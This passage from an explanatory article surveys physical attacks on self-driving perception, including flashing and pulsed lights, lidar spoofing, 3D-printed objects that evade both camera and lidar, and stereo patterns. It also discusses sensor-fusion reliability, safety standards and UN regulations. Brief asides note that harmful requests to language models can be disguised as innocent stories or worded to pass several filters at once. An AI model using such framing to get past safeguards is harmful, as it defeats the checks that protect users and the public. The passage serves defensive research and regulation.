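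Kühr and colleagues then replaced the infrared LEDs with coloured ones. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a stop sign to be misread in every frame, at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. An infrared filter does not block visible light. People can see these discs, but the spinning fan is nearly transparent when the LEDs are off, so an attacker could switch them on only for a chosen car.

### Flashing lights that disturb the whole picture

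A light can also disrupt object detection without forming any pattern. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, studied emergency-vehicle lights after 16 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with a flashing light on its roof, then ran public object detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the light off. When the light was flashing, the scores fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the four detectors and to 0.03 in one frame.

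The cause is flare. Bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the picture. When one lamp flashed about 1.3 times a second, the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. Similar swings appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras. The swings were worst in darkness, and confidence stayed high when there was enough surrounding light.

None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause, and Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector. But NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights.

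Their remedy, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside a copy retrained on pictures with added emergency lights, and combines the results. It can also remove flare from the picture before detection. On two detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33. Adding flare removal to one of the detectors increased processing time by about a quarter.

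Faster pulses exploit a different part of the camera. To capture bright and dark areas together, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range, or HDR. Merging assumes that the light stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a pulsing lamp. The extra light $Q_b$ that reaches exposure $b$ is proportional to

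$$E\int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt$$

where $W_b$ is the time during which the exposure is open, $p(t)$ is the lamp's output from 0 to 1, and $E$ is its strength at the camera. A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, which merging software can allow for. A pulsing lamp does not. One published sensor design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. At 120 pulses per second, the longest exposure catches about six pulses, while the shortest will often catch none. The merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

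The researchers tested seven cameras indoors from 2 metres away. Compared with steady light of the same measured brightness, the pulses cut image brightness by at least 80% in half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and a third of a home security camera's. Other cameras produced brighter pictures. In a camera that was not using HDR, 27% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging cannot be the only cause of the disturbance.

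The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device running the open-source software OpenPilot. The team tested it in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot had displayed a blocked path when it faced these objects without the lamp, but it displayed no path when the lamp was pulsing. The team did not examine the software's internal decisions or test a moving car.

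Distance seriously limits the attack, because $E$ falls with the square of the distance to the lamp. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would have little time to work, though a lamp on the vehicle ahead would have longer.

Domeke and colleagues' defence compares the exposures and discards the one that doesn't match the others before merging. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time with no false alarms, and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. The team corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so the test provides little evidence about pulses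 that corrupt two at once. A harmless change in lighting could also trigger the defence. It would probably miss slowly flashing emergency lights, because exposures taken within a few hundredths of a second would still match.

### Consistency over time and comparison with a map

More general checks don't depend on how an attacker made the image. A car could ignore any sign that appears only briefly, which would stop a 100-millisecond phantom. The attacker could then show the phantom for longer, but someone would be more likely to notice it. The check would also delay the car's reaction to real signs. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay.

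Flashing lights call for the opposite rule, since a real car may be detectable only in some frames. Object tracking is meant to bridge such gaps, but when Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to a detector, none made up for the lost detections. Trusting brief detections helps a car with emergency vehicles but makes it easier to fool with phantoms, so no single setting removes both problems.

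Checking signs against a map can expose a false speed limit however the attacker produced it. But Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones, where temporary signs matter. Maps also don't show pedestrians, so they can't expose a fake one. When the map and the camera disagree, the car still needs a rule for which to use. Using the lower speed limit would defeat the drone's 90 km/h sign, but a false 20 km/h sign on an 80 km/h road would then make the car brake, which may be what the attacker wants.

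The context network and the map help because they use information that the person making the false sign does not fully control. A language model's operator has less of this information, because someone who writes a harmful request can also write an innocent story around it, as if the attacker could fake the street as well as the sign. The operator does know some things independently of the wording, such as what the application is for, whether a passage came from the user or from a web page, and perhaps what the same account asked earlier. For example, an airline's booking assistant has no reason to explain how to make a nerve agent, however the request is worded. A general-purpose assistant has no such narrow purpose, so it is unclear which facts outside the text its operator could check and how many honest users those checks would turn away.

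## Combining cameras, lidar and radar

A car can also check its camera against sensors that work differently. Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into one description of the scene. It stops some attacks outright, because a sticker or a projected picture changes only what the camera records. It is much weaker against an object that misleads every sensor, and it helps little with things that only a camera can read, such as the number on a speed limit sign.

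### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is, because a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away.

Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. An echo that returns after 0.2 microseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map that can gain millions of points a second. Lidar works in the dark but records little about colour.

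Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed as well as distance. When an object approaches, its echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, an effect named after the physicist Christian Doppler. The change in frequency is

$$\Delta f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the object approaches and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, so an object closing at 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5,000 hertz.

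Radar measures an object's speed from the Doppler shift of its echo, which depends on the object's speed and the radar's wavelength. Paint changes neither, so a pattern that makes a camera's network miss a car doesn't affect the radar's measurement of its speed. Metal foil or a different shape can strengthen or weaken the echo, which may determine whether the radar detects the object at all, but the shift stays the same. To fake a speed, an attacker has to send radio signals to the radar, as some studies in the review by Khan and colleagues did. Radar also works in fog and rain. Its main weakness is that it measures direction coarsely, so it outlines objects poorly.

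### How a car combines the readings

In early fusion, the software joins raw data or simple features before it looks for objects. It might project the lidar points onto the camera image, using the known positions of both sensors, and give the result to one neural network. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the finished lists of objects. It often does this by projecting the lidar's box for an object into the image and accepting a match if that box and the camera's box overlap by more than a set amount. Many recent systems use an approach between these two, merging the sensors' features partway through a network.

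A network that merges features can be more accurate, but hand-written rules for late fusion are easier to inspect, and engineers can build safety requirements into them. They also make it clear what an attacker has to do:

| The car reports an object if | To hide a real object, an attacker must fool | To make a false one appear, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors detects it | both sensors | one sensor |
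| both of two sensors detect it | one sensor | both sensors |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | two sensors | two sensors |

With two sensors, any gain in protection against hiding attacks is offset by a loss of protection against appearing attacks. A third sensor removes this trade-off if all three can detect the object.

A learned fusion network has no such explicit rule. It gives each sensor whatever weight worked best in training, and that weight can be small. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published camera-radar systems by disturbing one sensor at a time in recorded drives. The eight camera disturbances included blur from dirt on the lens and distortion from an extra lens placed in front. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, although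 the radar data were intact. Three kinds of radar disturbance did much less damage.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to networks that rely on the camera's detailed features and filter out many of the sparse radar points. Some dependence on the camera is unavoidable, since a few radar echoes can't replace a detailed picture. The disturbances were crude, so the results don't measure how often a computed attack would succeed. But they show that an undisturbed sensor protects a car only if the software gives it enough weight. For example, the Tesla that slowed for a pedestrian projected onto the road had a working radar.

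### The arithmetic of independence

The best-known argument for using several sensors comes from the camera supplier Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers in the United States, about one per million hours of driving. It assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, with at most one fatal accident per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

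Their solution for sensing is to build three subsystems that use different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Let $p$ be the highest probability, in an hour of driving, that any one subsystem misses a danger. If two subsystems fail independently, the probability that both miss it is at most $p^2$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying by a factor $c$:

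$$P(\text{both miss}) \leq c\,p^2$$

The majority misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most $3cp^2$. The same reasoning applies to "ghosts", their word for dangers that do not exist. The probability of either kind of error is therefore at most

$$6\,c\,p^2$$

If $c$ is close to 1, the combined system can come close to one error in a billion hours even if each subsystem errs about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

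The weak point is $c$. Suppose two channels each miss a hazard once in 10,000 cases. If they are independent, they miss together once in 100 million. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses has a cause that defeats both, such as an unusual object that neither can detect. This is a common-cause failure, and it changes the result to

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$$

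With $\beta$ at 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million. The channels now miss together about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often as they would if all their misses were independent, even though 99% of them are.

The shared term also limits the gain from better sensors. Making each channel ten times more reliable makes independent joint misses 100 times rarer, but shared ones only ten times rarer. In Mobileye's formula, $c$ therefore grows as $p$ shrinks instead of staying constant. For subsystems that err once in 100,000 hours, if 1% of errors have a common cause, $c$ is about 1,000 and the bound rises to 600 times the target.

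Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting little dependence. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and snow disturb both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar may report ghosts because its pulses bounce off particles in the air. These are good reasons to expect a low $\beta$, but they don't measure it.

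Testing the channels separately can't measure how often they miss the same object. Engineers would need about 300 misses from one channel, none of them shared, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its misses are shared. At one miss per 10,000 hours, collecting those would take three million hours of driving. Engineers could shorten this by seeking out difficult conditions, but they could only test the conditions they thought of.

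All of these figures describe accidents. An attacker doesn't wait for a common cause to turn up but searches for one, and once an object defeats both channels, the chance that they fail together on that object may be close to 1, however rarely they fail in ordinary traffic. (Several filters around a language model face the same problem if one wording gets past them all.)

### What manufacturers chose

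Mobileye's 2017 design relies primarily on cameras, which are cheap, have a long range because of their high resolution, and record the texture needed to read lane markings, traffic lights and a pedestrian's intentions. A detailed map, built from data that ordinary cars collect, helps convert positions in the image into positions on the road. Radar and lidar form a complementary system that measures distance and speed directly and further reduces the error rate.

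Intel, which then owned Mobileye, explained the separation between channels more fully in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020). Weast objects to the usual practice of feeding every sensor into one model of the world. Such a system depends on all its sensors despite their redundancy, so mud on the front camera may leave it unable to interpret the rest. He proposes two channels, each able to drive safely on its own, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If each goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, he calculates that the pair will go 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000 hours within a few months.

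The calculation assumes that failures are fully independent. If 1% of them had a common cause, the result would fall from 100 million hours to about one million. That is below Weast's target of ten million, but still 20 times the 50,000 hours he gives as the time between injury crashes for human drivers.

His example also concerns a channel that is unavailable. Mud on a camera's lens may produce an obviously poor picture, so the car can switch to the other channel. If an attacker fools the camera channel, the picture is still clear, but the channel gives a wrong result with high confidence. The car then has conflicting results from two channels and no third to break the tie. The cautious choice is to brake if either channel detects a danger, but then the car brakes for false alarms from both.

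How much that matters depends on how much harm needless braking does. Weast treats it mainly as a comfort problem, because it causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But he also writes that human drivers often follow too closely to stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat ghosts as a safety problem when a car is travelling fast with another behind it. Their view seems to fit real traffic better, and it is why their formula counts ghosts as well as misses.

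Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras and lidar, as do the Chinese developers Baidu and Pony.ai. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the combination is attractive because it improves accuracy. Each sensor supplies what the other lacks: depth from lidar and texture from cameras.

Tesla relies on cameras. In May 2021 it stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built for North America. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide use of camera-based systems by Tesla and other large manufacturers to the systems' competitive performance. Mobileye's reasons for putting cameras first, especially price and resolution, also support Tesla's choice. The two companies disagree about whether cameras are reliable enough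 without a second kind of sensor.

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Complaints alone can't show whether radar would have prevented the braking. Radar can contradict a false detection by the camera, but it also produces false alarms. Weast gives the example of large metal plates on the road.

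### Objects that evade camera and lidar together

Fusion assumes that at least one sensor will be right. Cao and colleagues tried to break that assumption by changing an object's shape, which alters both the lidar's points and the way light falls on the object in a camera image. Stickers would barely affect lidar, because they change an object's colour but not its shape. A laser aimed at the lidar would need a second, precisely synchronised attack on the camera.

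Cao and colleagues started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, made of many small flat faces. A program moved the corners of these faces slightly, calculated what a camera and a lidar would record, and adjusted the corners again to make both detectors miss the object. The same kind of search produces adversarial stickers, but lidar made it harder. Many lidar detectors divide space into cells and summarise the points in each one. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and doesn't show which way to adjust the corners. During the search, they replaced this sharp boundary with a smooth approximation.

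They tested the shapes on software from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Three types of object, each placed into 100 recorded street scenes, escaped detection more than 91% of the time. An object designed to evade one fusion system also evaded another about 75% of the time. They then 3D-printed their designs. A lidar mounted on a real car missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene the object evaded both sensors at 17 to 18 of 20 random positions.

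In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone every time. Neither detector detected the altered cone in any frame, and a fusion rule can't recover an object that no sensor has reported.

These results are strong, but the attacker had considerable advantages. The researchers had full knowledge of the detection software and assumed that an attacker could record camera and lidar data on the target road beforehand. They tested late fusion with hand-written rules, not learned fusion, and never drove a full-size car at the object. They also left radar out of the fusion. They suggest that adding radar could make the attack harder, though changing an object's shape affects its radar echoes too. Separate radar-based emergency braking might also stop the car, but they point to a test in which such systems failed to prevent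 60% of crashes.

Standard defences helped only a little. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection. Retraining the camera's detector with altered objects reduced the rate to 69%. A faster form of adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks as the network learns, left it at 95%.

A later paper, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, used physical objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Khan and colleagues report that such objects can get past redundancy checks and that the materials include metal foil, which changes the radar echo. They class the attack as white-box, so it too requires detailed knowledge of the target. It still undermines a two-out-of-three vote, because one object in the road can interfere with all three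 sensors.

### False lidar points behind a real car

An attacker can exploit the camera's inability to measure distance without knowing anything about the car's software. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied lidar spoofing, in which a device receives the lidar's pulses and sends back laser light after a chosen delay. The delay sets the distance at which a false point appears. Earlier work showed that such a device could add as many as 200 false points to each scan.

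Fusion worked well against the simplest version of the attack, in which the attacker put a false car on an empty stretch of road. The camera had no matching object, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion systems.

The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead. The box drawn around it in the camera image covers everything along the same lines of sight, near or far. This region is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. If false points are inside the frustum but only 15 metres away, the fusion software can match them with the real car's image. It may then report a car at 15 metres, causing the vehicle to brake hard. Points placed behind the car can make it seem farther away than it is, which could cause a collision.

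This frustum attack worked on all eight detection systems in the study, three that used lidar alone and five that combined it with a camera. It also got past existing defences against lidar spoofing. The attacker needed to know only the real car's approximate position. A random cluster of points worked about as well as a careful copy of a car's outline.

Most of the evidence comes from more than 75 million simulated attacks on recorded data. The researchers showed that existing hardware could carry out the attack, but earlier groups using real lasers had only mild success in creating false objects. The car's width in the camera image could also expose the deception, since a car at 15 metres should look more than two and a half times as wide as the same car at 40 metres. The tested systems evidently made too little use of this difference. Radar would provide another check on the real car's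 distance, but these systems combined only cameras and lidar.

### A phantom pedestrian in simulation

Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attacked fusion, and three of those manipulated a single sensor. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it works.

Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack in which the attacker projects an infrared image of a pedestrian for the camera and sends false lidar points to the same place. The detector detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene, though the two were at different distances.

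Khan and colleagues simulated the attack without a laser or projector, which left out the difficult parts. They pasted a photograph of a real pedestrian into the camera image, matched its size and lighting to the scene, and inserted lidar points with the density of a real pedestrian at exactly the right spot. They acknowledge that the test ignored infrared filters, loss of light over distance, camera glare and the timing of lidar pulses. A real attacker would also have to align the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

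The test may also not have involved fusion at all. Khan and colleagues describe the detector, PointPillars, as a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as lidar-only. If Khan and colleagues used the standard version, the pasted photograph had no effect on the score. The test would then show only that a lidar detector trained to recognize pedestrians from lidar points accepts a realistic set of points as a pedestrian.

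### Two cameras with the same weakness

Adding sensors of the same kind helps when one breaks, but a single trick may fool them all. Stereo cameras provide a clear example. They estimate distance from two lenses set side by side, much as people do with two eyes. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

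$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the software takes a small area in the left picture and looks for the best match in the right one. Stripes or checks offer several equally good matches. As *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it formally, if the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels and $C(x,d)$ is the mismatch at a point $x$ for a shift $d$, then

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. Take a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart. An object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match about as well, and they correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

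Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo systems report. With the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in two traditional matching algorithms and in deep-learning models. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In one driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

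An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, but not every repeating pattern causes it. In a *DepthVanish* test, a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. Whether a pattern works may depend on how well it suits the camera, since Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how a stereo camera samples and aligns its pixels.

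The team's fix uses the similarity scores from matching to detect and suppress ambiguous distances. This addresses the cause directly, whereas a second stereo camera of the same design would probably make the same mistake. For this cause, $\beta$ in the earlier calculation would therefore be close to 1.

Cameras that face in different directions have a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues attacked networks that merge the pictures from all around a car into one overhead view. They computed a camouflage pattern in simulation, printed it and covered a full-size Audi with it. The camouflage hid the car from networks the attacker could not inspect in an average of 51% of the cases where those networks had detected it in normal paint. These networks were variants of the one used to compute the pattern, so the rate against a carmaker's own network could be lower. The pattern covered the whole car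 and appeared in every view, so extra cameras did not reliably expose the attack.

### The cost to an attacker

Engineers argued for fusion on grounds of ordinary reliability. Weast worries about mud and metal plates, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about weather and stray reflections. Neither paper's calculations account for an attacker trying to make the sensors fail together. Security researchers later recommended fusion as a defence, and it does help, but the failure rates engineers calculated for accidents don't apply to attacks.

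Fusion makes it considerably harder to hide an obstacle. McAfee's researchers altered a speed reading with two inches of tape, but to hide a cone from camera and lidar, Cao and colleagues needed the detection software, a simulation of both sensors and a 3D printer. Much of that work only has to be done once, however, because anyone with the finished design could print more copies. A frustum attack requires no knowledge of the software, but the attacker has to aim a laser at a moving car's lidar for long enough to affect how the car drives.

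An attacker with access to a parked car may find it easier to place tape over the lidar or camera itself. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes such an attack by researchers in Munich.

Fusion offers less protection against needless braking. If a car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, each added sensor gives an attacker another way to stop it. If the car brakes only when the sensors agree, it may ignore a real obstacle that only one of them has detected.

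Fusion makes attacks on road signs hardly any harder. Lidar and radar may detect a sign, but neither can reliably read a printed speed limit, so they couldn't be relied on to catch the error when tape fools a camera, as it did in 2020. An up-to-date map could reveal the error.

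## Safety standards and vehicle approval

The standards and laws that carmakers follow also separate accidents from attacks. Safety engineers handle failing parts, while security engineers handle break-ins. An adversarial sticker involves neither, because the camera works as designed and nobody has touched the car's software. Several of these standards and laws arguably cover such stickers, but few mention them explicitly, and none specifies how well a vehicle must resist them.

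### Faults, limits and break-ins

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the relevant engineering standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a camera going black or a chip corrupting a number. A detector that misses a stop sign with stickers on it hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, since every component is working as designed.

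ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation or because the designers overlooked something. Low sun shining into a camera is an example. A sticker also fits this description well, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers tape on a sign only if engineers regard the tape as damage rather than an attack. This distinction may not matter for McAfee's strip of tape, because a team that tests worn and defaced signs could well have found the problem. Such a team is much less likely to find, by chance, a pattern that someone computed.

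ISO/SAE 21434, a joint standard from ISO and the engineering society SAE International, covers vehicle cybersecurity from design to disposal. A sticker placed to cause harm belongs under this standard because it is a deliberate attack, but the way it works fits less well. Encryption, authentication and access control protect data inside the car or on its way there, whereas a sticker changes the light before it reaches the lens.

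Newer documents deal with learned components directly. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared how nine standards and laws treat the weaknesses of neural networks. They found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data). UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly lists adversarial vulnerability among the problems a developer must address and requires a rigorous justification for every safety claim.

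### The sticker as a safety hazard

Because a sticker attack concerns both safety and security, Pavlitska and colleagues analyzed its risks using the methods of both disciplines. Both analyses start from the same camera-based perception module in a car at SAE Level 3 or 4. Such a car drives itself under certain conditions, and at Level 4 it doesn't rely on a person to take over.

The safety method, from ISO 26262, is hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers imagine the function going wrong in a particular driving situation and rate three factors:

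| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: most drivers meet the situation less than once a year | E4: it arises on almost every drive |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

Adding the three class numbers gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which determines how strict the development process must be. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

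Pavlitska and colleagues give adversarial misclassification the worst controllability class, C3, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. They derive the safety goal that perception must be robust against manipulated sensor inputs. A car with an attentive driver would get a milder rating. McAfee's driver braked when the Tesla began to accelerate towards 85 mph. If nearly every driver would do the same, the class would be C1 and the ASIL two levels lower.

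Exposure is much harder to rate. In ISO 26262, it measures how often a driving situation arises, not how often the system fails in it. Suppose a driverless car could miss a stop sign and kill someone, which makes it S3 and C3. If engineers define the situation as "approaching a stop sign", it arises on almost every drive, and the result is ASIL D. If they define it as "approaching a stop sign that someone has altered to fool the detector", it almost never arises, and the same car and sticker get ASIL A. The standard was designed for malfunctions, which have causes inside the car, so engineers can normally separate the cause from the situation. A sticker is a cause on the road, so engineers can count it as part of the situation.

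### The sticker as a security threat

The security method in ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what needs protecting, describe how someone might attack it, and rate each attack's impact and feasibility, without estimating how often it will happen.

Pavlitska and colleagues consider a scenario in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a perception network detect an empty road. They rate the impact high because the attack could cause a crash, and the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is high, and they propose reducing it through physical robustness and adversarial training. They give the same ratings to a crafted object placed in the scene. They rate flickering lights that slow perception medium for impact, feasibility and overall risk.

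Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement and don't rest on incident data or a panel of experts. At least one rating seems doubtful. They rate slipping manipulated images into a network's training data as highly feasible, and more feasible than the sticker attack. For a carmaker that collects its own images, the sticker attack is probably more feasible, since anyone can walk up to a road sign.

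A single rating for "sticker" also groups attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. ISO/SAE 21434 suggests judging feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Copying McAfee's tape takes a minute and no expertise, while designing Cao and colleagues' cone took detailed knowledge of the target's software. Most of the published sign patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars didn't work. The rating can also change without any change to the car, because once someone publishes a design that works, the next attacker no longer needs the expertise to create one.

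Safety and security analyses can rank the same weakness differently. Neural networks sometimes produce physically absurd detections, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Pavlitska and colleagues consider this a fairly small safety problem, partly because a driver might regain control, but a bigger security problem, because an attacker could cause such errors on purpose.

### Why frequencies suit accidents better than attacks

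For chance events, engineers can add up the harm from every scene a car might meet, weighted by how often it occurs:

$$R_{\text{chance}}=\sum_s p(s)\,h(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the frequency of scene $s$ and $h(s)$ is the harm to expect from it. An attacker doesn't draw scenes at random. If $A$ is the set of scenes an attacker is able to create, and $q$ is the probability that someone attacks, the risk in the worst case is

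$$R_{\text{attack}}=q\,\max_{s\in A}h(s)$$

Suppose a detector misreads 1,000 equally rare and dangerous patterns, and its developers fix 999 of them. This cuts the risk from chance by 99.9%, but the risk from an attacker who can find the last pattern stays the same, although finding it may take longer.

The probability $q$ is also much less stable than a failure rate. ISO 26262's target for the strictest level is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can work towards such a target because a component's failure rate next year will resemble this year's. The rate of attacks could jump within days of someone posting a working design online, so a long record without attacks is weak evidence about the future. Attacks also cluster, because one altered sign can cause errors in every passing car that runs the same software.

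Security researchers can measure how often a given pattern works on a real car and how much effort it took to find. These measurements help them judge how feasible an attack is, but not how many attacks to expect per million miles.

### What Regulation 155 requires

The ISO standards are voluntary, but many countries require carmakers to meet *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cybersecurity. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years. It must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The approval authority also tests a sample of these protections, concentrating on the highest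 risks. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them for attacks and report at least once a year.

Stickers on signs could be excluded because cybersecurity is defined as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker does nothing to the camera, which is the electronic component. They could also be included because a "threat" is defined broadly, as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person, and the risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" in addition to a long annex of listed threats.

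The closest entry in the annex is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet used to tamper with a magnetic sensor connected to the gearbox. In principle this is the same attack as a sticker, since the sensor still works but the attacker has changed what it measures. The annex's listed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which makes sense for a gearbox but not for road signs, because a carmaker can't control access to every sign.

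Other entries in UNECE's annex also come close to covering physical attacks on perception. One covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and lists security controls on systems with remote access as the mitigation. Another requires the vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but a painted sign can't carry a cryptographic signature for the car to check, as a radio message can. The most useful entry for perception is optional and appears beside threats such as falsified mileage. It suggests that comparing data from different sources "could" reduce attacks on sensor data.

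If the listed protections don't suit a risk, the manufacturer must find others that do. An authority that considers stickers a relevant risk could therefore demand a defence, while another could approve the same car without one. To limit such differences, authorities must share their methods and minimum performance levels in a common database, and they can take disagreements to a UN working party.

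### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules exist in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

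Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. A co-chair of the drafting group described the rules this way to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, summarises the requirements. The manufacturer must run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits. It must test by simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The requirements for how the automated driving system (ADS) drives are broad. One, for example, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance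 limits and required no particular technology.

#### The safety case

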